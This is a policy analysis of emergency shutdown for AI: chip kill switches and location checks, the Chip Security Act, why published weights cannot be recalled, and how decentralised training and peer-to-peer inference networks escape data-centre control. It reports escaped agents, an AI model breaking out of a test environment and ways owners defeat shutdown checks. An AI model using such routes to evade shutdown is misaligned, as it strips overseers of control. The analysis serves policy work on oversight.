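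Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor through which someone could control them remotely. The regulator published no technical evidence that they did. The regulator had a motive for raising the alarm, since the Chinese government wants companies to buy domestic chips. But the suspicion had some basis, because members of Congress had proposed putting location checks in exported chips.

A few days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, went beyond the denial and argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that no chip should have a kill switch. He called a built-in switch a gift to hackers and hostile states. He rejected the comparison with a phone that its owner can find or wipe remotely, because the owner chooses and controls those features. Aguirre uses the same comparison to argue that a hardware switch is feasible. The phone does show that a chip can enforce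 a remote command, even against a thief who is holding it. But a government's switch would work against the chip's owner, who would be a much more capable opponent than a thief.

Reber also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have kept copies of the keys. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found the chip's best-known flaw, which let users keep the encryption while bypassing the government's access. The case is therefore better evidence that owners may escape a built-in control than that outsiders may seize it.

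Nvidia's tracking software is consistent with Reber's position as long as it is optional and cannot stop a chip. But in November 2026, Nvidia made the software compulsory for some customers. A suspicious buyer might also wonder whether a later update could do more than read data, but the program that runs on the customer's servers is open source, so anyone can examine it.

### The Chip Security Act

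The Chip Security Act, the bill behind much of this dispute, was close to passing by early December 2026. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group later introduced a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Senate then included the measure in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the provisions with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

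On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to keep the measure in the final defence package. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this was the last approval the negotiators needed. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence package every year for more than half a century.

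The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. A text submitted to the House Rules Committee (2025) gave the department one year to impose the requirement and limited it to technology that was feasible when the law took effect. These terms favour software checks and audits over a new generation of chips. An earlier draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would even have accepted periodic on-site inventories or certification by an American company that kept control of the chips.

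None of this is a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says signal-delay checks would confirm only a chip's approximate region, not what it was computing. The law could still help in an emergency shutdown, because a government that knows where the chips are also knows which operators to call. Critics doubt that tracking is the best way to stop smuggling. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* recommends closer checks on customers, resellers and cloud companies instead. These would identify who is using the chips, which location checks cannot do.

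### Who else could use the switch

Reber's warning about hackers applies most directly to a switch operated remotely. If a signed command could stop every Nvidia chip, anyone who stole the signing key could shut down a large part of the world's AI computing at once, including systems that hospitals and banks use. A mistake could be almost as harmful. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers.

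With expiring licences, a thief who stole the issuer's key could write new licences and keep chips running, but could not use the key to cancel licences the chips already held. An attacker who wanted to stop the chips would have to keep the issuer offline until those licences ran out. Back-up issuers and longer licences would make this harder, although longer licences would also delay a legitimate shutdown. Separate keys for different regions or groups of chips would limit the damage from one theft.

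Defenders of built-in switches can also point out that chipmakers already hold keys for signing firmware, and that a malicious update signed with a stolen key could do great harm today. But operators normally choose when to install an update and can test it on a few machines first. A kill switch has to work without their consent, which removes one of their main protections. Location reporting is much less dangerous because a thief who took over the reporting system would learn where chips were but could not shut them down.

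### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

The commercial objection has a precedent in satellites. In 1998 Congress placed commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US restrictions. A former congressman who voted for the 1998 law recalls this in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) and expects the same to happen with AI chips. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

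The satellite case is stronger evidence than Huawei's sales. Huawei grew before the United States required any tracking device, while Washington restricted the best American chips and Beijing promoted Chinese ones. Its growth shows that an alternative exists, but not that buyers are avoiding a switch. Outside China, customers have more to lose by giving up Nvidia, because so much AI software is written for its chips. Many would probably accept a location check, but a remote off-switch would be much harder to sell, especially after Anthropic's customers in allied countries lost access to Fable without warning in June 2026.

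Secrecy would make this worse. The H20 dispute began without any proof of a switch, so a manufacturer cannot avoid suspicion by leaving one out. An open design that buyers could inspect might reassure some of them, but it would not satisfy a government that objected to American control as such.

### The chips already in use

A built-in switch does not affect chips sold before it existed, but their share of total computing capacity would fall quickly if capacity kept growing. Suppose total capacity is *C* when every new chip begins to carry the switch, and grows *g*-fold each year. After *n* years the total is *C* × *gⁿ*, and the old chips provide at most *C*, so their share is at most 1/*gⁿ*.

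Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The table compares this rate with a slower one.

| Years after all new chips carry the switch | Share without it if capacity grows 3.3-fold a year | Share without it if capacity doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 9% | 25% |
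| 3 | 3% | 13% |

This result depends mainly on the assumption that *all* new chips carry the switch. If a fraction *s* of new capacity comes from manufacturers that leave it out, the share without a switch after *n* years of *g*-fold annual growth is 1/*gⁿ* + *s*(1 − 1/*gⁿ*). With *s* at 20% and growth of 3.3-fold a year, 22% of all capacity would still lack the switch after three years, and the share would never fall below 20%. In the long run, Chinese manufacturers outside the scheme would matter much more than old American chips.

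Even if old chips were only a small share of the total, they could still provide a large amount of computing power. They would include the chips that trained today's frontier models, and they could keep running those models until they wore out. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) raises the possibility that updates could add location checks to some older chips, and TRT World reported that Nvidia was exploring support for two older generations. But the owners whose chips most need an off-switch are the least likely to install one voluntarily.

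### Owners who tamper with their chips

Someone who owns a chip can spend months tampering with it in private, whereas a customer of a hosted model never touches the hardware. Location checks depend on a secret key inside the chip, and an owner who extracted the key could have another machine in a permitted country answer in the smuggled chip's place. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences instead of a stored key. The method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A fingerprint would protect the location check but would not prevent an owner from disabling an off-switch.

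Petrie and colleagues rely on the protective enclosure. The inspections that CSET recommends could find chips that someone had opened or moved. These measures would probably deter a commercial smuggler, who has to defeat the protection on thousands of chips and still make a profit. A state with its own chip laboratories would be harder to deter, because it would need to find a reliable method only once and could then apply it to every chip of that type. A built-in switch is therefore more reliable against accidents and ordinary companies than against a rival government that has decided to keep its AI running.

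### One key or several

The US government could act quickly with a switch that it alone controlled, but China would have strong reason to remove the switch or buy other chips. China might resist less if using the switch required digital keys from several states. The administrators of the internet's address system already protect its most important signing key in a similar way. At each of the two sites that hold the key, at least three of seven designated people must take part before anyone can use it.

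With expiring licences, the number of signatures needed to renew a licence determines how many states it takes to stop a chip. If there are *n* keyholders and a renewal needs *m* signatures, a shutdown happens when at least *n* − *m* + 1 of them refuse to sign. For three states, the choices are:

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | Three | Any one state can keep dangerous chips running |
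| Two of three | Two | Two allies can shut down the third state's chips |
| Three of three | One | Any one state can shut down everyone's chips |

The middle option protects against a single stolen key and a single reckless government, but it depends heavily on who holds the third key. China would be very unlikely to accept a scheme in which the United States and a close ally could outvote it. A neutral third keyholder might help, if both sides could agree on one.

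Requiring several keys also slows an emergency stop. The internet's keyholders usually meet four times a year, on dates fixed long in advance. Governments facing an escaped agent would have to agree within hours, and some might suspect their rivals of inventing the evidence. One solution is to let each state act alone to stop chips on its own territory and require several keys only for chips abroad. The United States could then halt an agent in Virginia without asking China. This would require location checks that the chips' owners could not fake.

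Adding keyholders would not remove the buyer's doubts about the manufacturer, which could have kept a hidden key. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source partly so that others can look for such weaknesses. A buyer in Beijing would still have to confirm that the delivered chips matched the published design.

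## Models that anyone can download and run

On 29 October 2026 the French company Mistral put the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on Hugging Face for anyone to download, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports. Co-founder Guillaume Lample said companies could build cyber defences on the model without fearing that it would suddenly disappear, according to Ortiz (2026), in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*. Because anyone can download and run a copy, neither Mistral nor the French government can now switch the model off.

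### Why nobody can undo a release

The weights of Mistral's model take up about 1,050 GB. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can download them in about two hours and twenty minutes, and a data-centre link ten times as fast needs about a quarter of an hour. Each download is a complete copy, and its owner can pass it on without asking Mistral.

Downloaded copies of a model don't report back to the developer. The weights are only numbers, and a separate program loads them and does the calculations. Mistral could supply a program that needed regular permission to continue, but an operator could replace it with one that didn't.

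Mistral could delete the download page or issue a new licence, but neither would stop copies that are already running. Deleting the page would slow the model's spread a little. The current licence allows commercial use and further training, but companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Mistral. Mistral could sue a cloud company that broke this rule, but it would have much more trouble suing an anonymous user whose server it could not find.

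In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies, but the model remained easy to find.

Open-weight models also spread under other names. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Anyone trying to stop every copy of a dangerous model would also have to find the renamed models built on it.

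Some safeguards disappear when users run a model themselves. Mistral warns that the protections on its API do not automatically carry over to downloaded copies, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). The refusals trained into the model do carry over. In Mistral's own tests, Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but that figure is weak evidence of how a copy retrained to refuse less would respond.

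### What one copy needs

Mistral Large 4 has about 1,050 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. It uses only about 52 billion of them at each step, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*. Each step uses four of the model's 128 specialised subnetworks, plus a shared one. The selection keeps changing, so a fast server has to hold all the parameters in memory.

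The memory needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one:

- At one byte each, the weights need 1,050 GB. Eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 GB each provide 1,128 GB, so the model just fits, with 78 GB left for the text it is working on.
- At half a byte each, the weights need about 525 GB. Nvidia's compressed format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of numbers, which adds roughly 66 GB. Five of the same chips could hold the result.

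Mistral's documentation also shows the model running on eight chips. Eight-chip servers cost several hundred thousand dollars each, but cloud companies rent them out by the hour.

A patient hobbyist could run the model without any AI chips, so no switch built into those chips would prevent it. At half a byte per parameter, the computer has to read about 52 × 0.5 = 26 GB from memory for each token. A large ordinary server that reads 400 GB per second could produce at most 15 tokens per second, and probably fewer in practice. This is too slow for a business with many customers but fast enough for one person.

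### When data centres become a point of control again

Serving a model to many people takes much more hardware than running it for one person. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that publishing weights does not by itself spread a capability widely. Running a model at scale takes specialised chips, which usually sit in centralised clusters and cost more than most people can afford. A government can therefore intervene at the cluster even when it cannot recall the weights.

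The size of the operation needed depends on the efficiency of the hardware. Nvidia advertises that its GB200 system can run Mistral Large 3, the smaller predecessor of Large 4, at more than 5 million tokens per second per megawatt, with each user receiving 40 tokens per second. At that rate, *N* users or agents active at once need 40*N* / 5,000,000 megawatts. Nvidia also says the GB200 system performs up to ten times as well as the older H200, so the last column of the table assumes a tenth of this efficiency.

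| Users or agents active at once | Power at Nvidia's figure | Power at a tenth of that efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 10 kW | 100 kW |
| 100,000 | 0.8 MW | 8 MW |
| 1 million | 8 MW | 80 MW |
| 10 million | 80 MW | 800 MW |

These are rough figures from Nvidia, which sells the hardware. Large 4 is bigger than the model Nvidia tested, and running agents that work through long documents takes more memory than answering people's short questions. Even so, the differences between the rows are large enough to be useful.

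A service with a million simultaneous users needs a data centre with a substantial electricity supply, and an authority can find the owner. The group in the first row, which has as many agents as OpenAI's July incident, is more worrying because it might run on a rack or two in an ordinary building. Kryś and colleagues are right about mass services, but their argument is less reassuring about a dangerous group of agents. Authorities can rely on data centres as a point of control only once there are around a hundred thousand simultaneous agents, and that threshold may rise as chips improve.

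### How much time a switch over closed models buys

Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by months. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the lag was about three months on average. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported a lag of four to eight months. Faster progress in 2026 may have widened or narrowed the gap.

The latest comparisons show that a gap remained in late 2026, but they do not measure it in months. Mistral published blind tests of coding answers in which graders preferred the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases. Large 4 did at least as well as the leading Chinese open-weight models. On a cybersecurity index, it scored 51%, behind open-weight models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek at 56% and 57%. Mistral's chart for that index includes no closed models, so it does not show how far ahead they are.

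The sooner a government shuts down a model after its release, the longer the shutdown delays public access to similar abilities. If open-weight models trail closed models by *g* months and a government shuts down a closed model *t* months after its release, similar abilities will be available for download about *g* − *t* months after the shutdown. With a six-month gap, a shutdown after two months gives a delay of about four months. The US government shut down Fable three days after its release, so the delay would have been almost as long as the gap if the government had left the controls in place.

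A particular dangerous ability may reach open models sooner or later than general coding skill, so the average gap can be misleading. The shutdown may also lengthen the gap, since developers of open-weight models can no longer train on the closed model's answers. However long the gap is, governments and companies could use the extra months to repair vulnerable software or prepare hospitals for new kinds of attack.

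Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at the AI Security Institute, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. It did not try to breach other companies' websites.

### Do open weights make kill switches pointless?

The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can stop every copy.
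2. Some copies will run where no cooperative authority can reach them.
3. Open-weight models will soon match any closed model that a government might want to stop.
4. A switch that misses some capable systems is useless.

It is hard to dispute that published weights are out of reach. The claim that downloadable models soon catch up with the leading ones is roughly right if "soon" means months. Who runs the copies determines how many of them are beyond any authority's control.

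The argument is strongest for a hobbyist's private copy. An order to Mistral would have no effect on it. Police could seize the server or an internet provider could disconnect it, but somebody would have to find it first. People can do real harm with such copies. In October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Shutting down American closed models would not have stopped those hackers.

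Unlike the agents in OpenAI's incident, an escaped agent built on an open-weight model does not have to steal its own weights, because it can download them from a public page. It would still need a large server for each new copy, so cloud companies and the owners of hacked machines would have chances to notice it.

A foreign cloud service is much easier to stop. Suppose a company in Singapore sells access to Large 4 and runs 100,000 agents for its customers. It has an electricity contract, a bank account and directors who must obey Singaporean law. The US government cannot simply order it to stop, although the "hosted service" wording of the AI Kill Switch Act could cover a large American company offering the same model. Singapore's government can act within hours if it has the legal power and trusts the warning. The difficulties are legal authority and international cooperation, and governments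 can prepare for both.

Outsiders cannot shut down a state's own cluster if the state refuses to stop it. No foreign court can seize the machines, and a switch built into the chips would work only if the state's engineers could not disable it. Open weights are only part of the reason, since China has its own frontier developers and could run an unpublished Chinese model. Open release matters more for a country without such developers, because it can then run its own copy of a model instead of renting access to one.

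An incomplete kill switch can still be useful, even if the other premises of the argument against it are true. OpenAI could end the July incident by stopping its own jobs, regardless of whether Kimi or DeepSeek existed. A switch that covers only closed models can stop a particular failure at a particular company, though it cannot keep a dangerous ability out of the world for long.

### What open release protects

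Open-weight models are hard to stop because they can run independently of their developers, and that independence is also much of the argument for them. A hospital with its own copy could keep using it during an order like the one that closed Fable in June. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face reportedly used a Chinese one to investigate the July attack.

Investors seem to value this independence. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung. Some coverage linked demand for European models to the American restrictions in June. The investment followed the restrictions, but they may not have caused it, because Mistral was already growing and had other attractions.

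Open release does not guarantee resilience. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that institutions relying on a shared model may all fail together. If thousands of hospitals ran the same open-weight model and someone found a serious flaw, each hospital would have to install the fix itself, whereas the developer of a closed model could fix every customer's service at once.

Research is a stronger argument for releasing model weights. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model's internal workings, test whether it resists being shut down and repeat one another's experiments, all without the developer's permission. Findings from open models may not apply fully to the most capable closed ones, but researchers can at least check the methods.

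Open weights also limit the power of a government or company that might misuse a kill switch. Kryś and colleagues add that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political influence.

These benefits make a convincing case for releasing most of today's models. That case becomes harder to defend as models get better at attacking hospitals or power grids, because nobody can withdraw a mistaken release. Developers should therefore have to provide stronger evidence that a model is safe before publishing it than before offering it through an API, where they can still correct an error.

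### China's limits on its own releases

Chinese companies have become the main suppliers of open-weight models. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) that officials had already discussed new limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

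On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some model weights. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that a model's core technology may be covered if the model meets any one of several conditions: at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a leading position worldwide. Exporters of covered technology would need a licence. The draft would ban some exports, including certain tools that write malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure.

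The proposal is less severe for open models than it first appears. It would not cover technology already in the public domain, and exports of open-source AI could receive automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through APIs and websites, as Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

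The licensing rules were still a draft in late November, but a temporary registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. It covers companies that license model weights for use abroad. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that its exact scope is unsettled. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing can close off the supply, though it is not doing so now.

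Some companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3 in August. The timing suggests that official pressure had some influence, though the companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best models closed.

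An export licence helps with a shutdown mainly because it applies before a model's weights are published. After that, Chinese regulators, like Mistral, can hold back the next model but cannot recall a published one from a server in Brazil.

### American and European rules

The United States has generally supported open release. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish their weights, and American export rules generally do not cover technology that is already public. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Commerce Department formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

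The debate in Washington is now largely about whether to ban or restrict Chinese models. A ban could remove them from American cloud services, where Z.ai already offers its products. But it would be hard to enforce against private copies, and even harder against a model like Rakuten's, which is built on a Chinese model but has a different name.

The EU exempts providers of freely licensed models from some duties under the AI Act, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Mistral has not made clear how the Act classifies Large 4. Ortiz reports that Mistral trained the model on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed at a common precision, they would pass the threshold in 29 days. Training a model of this size often takes longer, so Large 4 may well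 have passed it.

Providers of models with systemic risk must assess dangers, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. If the European Commission used its power to request a model's withdrawal, the provider of a published model could do little more than take down the official downloads.

### Staged release and duties for cloud companies

In a staged release, a developer offers a model through an API before publishing its weights. The developer can watch for misuse and still close the service if something goes wrong. Mistral did this with Large 4, opening a preview on 6 October and publishing the weights 23 days later.

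But Mistral changed the model between previewing and publishing it. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning improved its coding and cyber abilities, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%. The preview may have missed problems that appear only in the stronger version. It would be better for a developer to freeze the final version, let independent testers try to remove its safeguards, and publish it only after they had reported. This could take months, and the developer might lose customers to a competitor that published sooner.

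Once a model has been published, cloud companies are in a better position to act than its developer. They can require proof of identity from customers who rent large numbers of chips and keep an emergency contact for each one. When they receive a valid order, they can shut down a customer's servers without reading the customer's data.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November introduces some of these checks for another purpose. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Data centres must check who owns or controls their customers.

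That threshold is too high for an emergency shutdown. At eight H200 chips per copy, 750 chips could run 93 copies of Large 4. The chips would draw roughly a megawatt. At a tenth of Nvidia's advertised efficiency, that could support about 12,500 agents, ten times as many as communicated in OpenAI's July incident. A lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous uses but would also burden universities and small companies that rent a few servers.

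Customers could also divide their work among several providers. The American rule adds together the computing power of linked data centres, but separate copies of a finished model don't need to exchange data. Cloud companies would probably need to share information about customers to notice this. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that customer checks and monitoring were being developed too slowly to prevent companies from splitting up training this way, and splitting up inference is easier.

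## Networks with no single operator

A private copy of Mistral Large 4 has one operator, and an authority that finds the server can stop it. In some networks, however, many owners each contribute a machine, and together the machines train or run a single model. To stop that model, an authority would have to find most of the owners or something they all depend on.

### How low-communication training works

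In ordinary training, each chip calculates how the weights should change to fit its own batch of data, and the chips combine these changes before the next step. They do this several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Cables inside a data centre are fast enough for this. Internet connections are roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower, according to Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms*, a defence of the technology by a company that develops it.

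For a model with 10 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one exchange is 20 GB, or 160 gigabits, and takes 160 seconds at one gigabit per second. Over 100,000 steps, the machines would spend 185 days just exchanging data. Home connections are much slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that ordinary training of a 671-billion-parameter model would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

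The best-known solution came from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, had each participant train alone for hundreds of steps before sharing a summary of what had changed:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights and its own share of the data.
2. Each trains its copy alone for, say, 500 steps.
3. Each subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends the difference.
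4. The network averages the differences, updates the shared weights and starts the next round.

If *θ* stands for the shared weights and *θᵢ* for participant *i*'s weights after training alone, the average difference between them across *k* participants is Δ = (1/*k*) Σ(*θ* − *θᵢ*). The simplest update replaces *θ* with *θ* − *α*Δ, where *α* sets how far to move. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the previous update into the next one.

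If the machines in the example exchange data once every 100 steps and use one byte per number instead of two, traffic falls 200-fold, which cuts the 185 days to about 22 hours.

With this method, using eight participants and 500 steps between exchanges, Douillard and colleagues got slightly better predictions than ordinary training gave with the same data and computing power. However, their largest model had only 400 million parameters, and the method becomes less efficient as the number of participants grows. Epoch AI cites later results in which going from one participant to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. Extending that trend suggests that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing as a data centre to get the same model.

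Later methods also shrink the summary. SparseLoCo divides it into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. A block then takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 1/146 of the 131,072 bits needed at four bytes per number. Each machine adds most of what it held back to its next summary, so smaller changes can still be sent later.

### The largest runs so far

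SparseLoCo made possible what appears to be the largest training run with many independent owners as of late 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run, in which at least 70 participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. Two earlier runs that also trained a model from scratch, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, had admitted only approved participants.

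The table compares Covenant-72B with three predecessors. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, organised both INTELLECT runs, and Nous Research organised Consilience on its Psyche network. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Run | Model and training | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 groups of eight chips at once | 32.7% on MMLU |
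| INTELLECT-2 | Further training of an existing 32-billion-parameter model | More than 800 machines or clusters | Apparently worse than the model it started from |
| Consilience (Psyche) | 40 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants | 24.2% on MMLU, in a version from its first run |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | At least 70 in total, up to 20 per round | 67.1% on MMLU |

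INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning, which suits scattered machines well. Most participants only had to generate attempts at problems, and could do so with a version of the model a few steps out of date. The machines generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the weights. Kryś and colleagues cite benchmark results in which the finished model did worse than the original, but they caution that the cause may be reinforcement learning in general rather than the decentralised set-up.

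Covenant-72B was the first of these models to compete with conventionally trained ones of similar size. It scored slightly higher on MMLU than Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 was already an old model by then, as Meta had published it in 2023.

0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant's record, saying it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model eight months earlier using technology developed with China Mobile. Its announcement stresses that the machines had slow connections, not that they had independent owners, so this may be a different kind of achievement. A company can also spread training over its own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* illustrates such a run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The owner could stop that run as easily as any other.

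In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The gap remained about as large after Covenant-72B. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³. That is within the range Epoch AI gave for earlier runs, and about a twentieth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

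The gap may narrow, since the computing used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold at the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because somebody has to supply the hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, at its peak could have delivered roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That would be about 40 times Covenant's total, but short of the frontier. A network with as much hardware as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could train a frontier model. Bitcoin pays the people who supply its hardware, and an AI network on that scale would probably need to do the same.

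The training gap offers limited reassurance about emergency shutdowns, because instead of training a dangerous model themselves, the owners of a network can download one that a well-funded company has already published.

### Running one model on many machines

A large model consists of layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as input. In peer-to-peer inference, each machine holds a few consecutive layers. The first machine processes the user's text and sends its result to the second, and so on until the last machine produces a token. The process then repeats for the next token.

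Petals, a research project released in 2022, had no single operator. Volunteers' graphics cards could together run BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, at about one token per second, which was slow but usable.

The delay comes mainly from the number of handovers, not the amount of data. In a model as wide as Covenant-72B, each handover contains 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 KB at two bytes each, which even a home connection can send in milliseconds. But a network running Mistral Large 4 on gaming cards with 24 GB of memory would need a chain of at least 25 cards, because the weights take up about 590 GB in Nvidia's compressed format. If each handover takes 50 milliseconds, one token takes 1.25 seconds. An agent would be very slow to write a long program at that speed, although the network could work on many agents' requests at the same time.

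A network also needs spare copies of each part, because people turn off their computers. Suppose there are *k* parts with *r* copies each, and an authority switches off a random fraction *f* of the machines. The chance that at least one copy of every part survives is about (1 − *fʳ*)*ᵏ*. With 25 parts and five copies of each, 125 machines in all, this gives:

| Share of machines switched off | Chance that the model still works |
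|---|---|
| 25% | 98% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 75% | 0.1% |

Partial coverage is therefore nearly useless at first and then suddenly effective. Unlike a set of complete copies, a split model also stops if the authority finds all five machines holding any one part. But if the weights are public, another owner can download the missing part and reconnect the chain.

Training can be split in the same way. Pluralis did this in June 2026 with an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of different graphics cards, some of them from gaming computers, according to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article by an investor in the field. Machines training a larger model spend relatively less time waiting for one another, because doubling a model's width doubles the data in each handover but roughly quadruples the calculations.

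### Paying strangers to take part

An open network needs ways to attract contributors and prevent cheating. Covenant-72B used Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers) that pays contributors in its own digital currency. The industry also calls units of such a currency tokens, but they are unrelated to tokens of text.

A program called a validator chose which participants' contributions to use, up to 20 per round. It tested a contribution by measuring how well the model predicted a small sample of text before and after the contribution was applied. Each participant was assigned its own share of the data and received a negative score if its contribution helped more on other data than on that share. This caught participants who copied someone else's work. Participants then downloaded the selected contributions and updated their copies of the model.

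The payments make such a network harder to stop by removing participants. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work each round, and the validator used work from 16.9 of them. When someone left, another participant was usually ready to take their place and earn the reward. Police who seized a few participants' servers would have disrupted the run very little.

### The "no off-switch" argument

Kryś and colleagues argue that networks like these could remove the data centre as the last point of control over a published model. In a true peer-to-peer network, the machines assign tasks and combine updates among themselves. New machines join without approval, and other participants check their work with cryptographic proofs. If one machine fails, the rest reorganise and continue. There may be nobody to hold accountable and no obvious place to intervene during training or inference.

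Kryś and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that no training network was yet fully decentralised. They write that updates usually still pass through a single server, or an organisation still coordinates the machines. Covenant-72B had both kinds of centralisation, although anyone with the hardware could join.

**Coordinating services.** The participants uploaded their updates to storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American company, instead of connecting to one another directly, and the validator read the updates there. If Cloudflare had closed those accounts, training would have stopped until somebody switched to another service. Whoever ran the validator could also have stopped selecting contributions. An authority could therefore probably have halted the run within hours, but the run might have restarted within days.

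**Lead developers.** Covenant AI's staff managed the training run. They extended one phase when fewer participants joined than expected, and adjusted the size of the updates when progress slowed. A court could order such a team to stop, but by then others may have what they need to continue the training. For example, Lidin and colleagues published intermediate versions of the weights as well as the final one.

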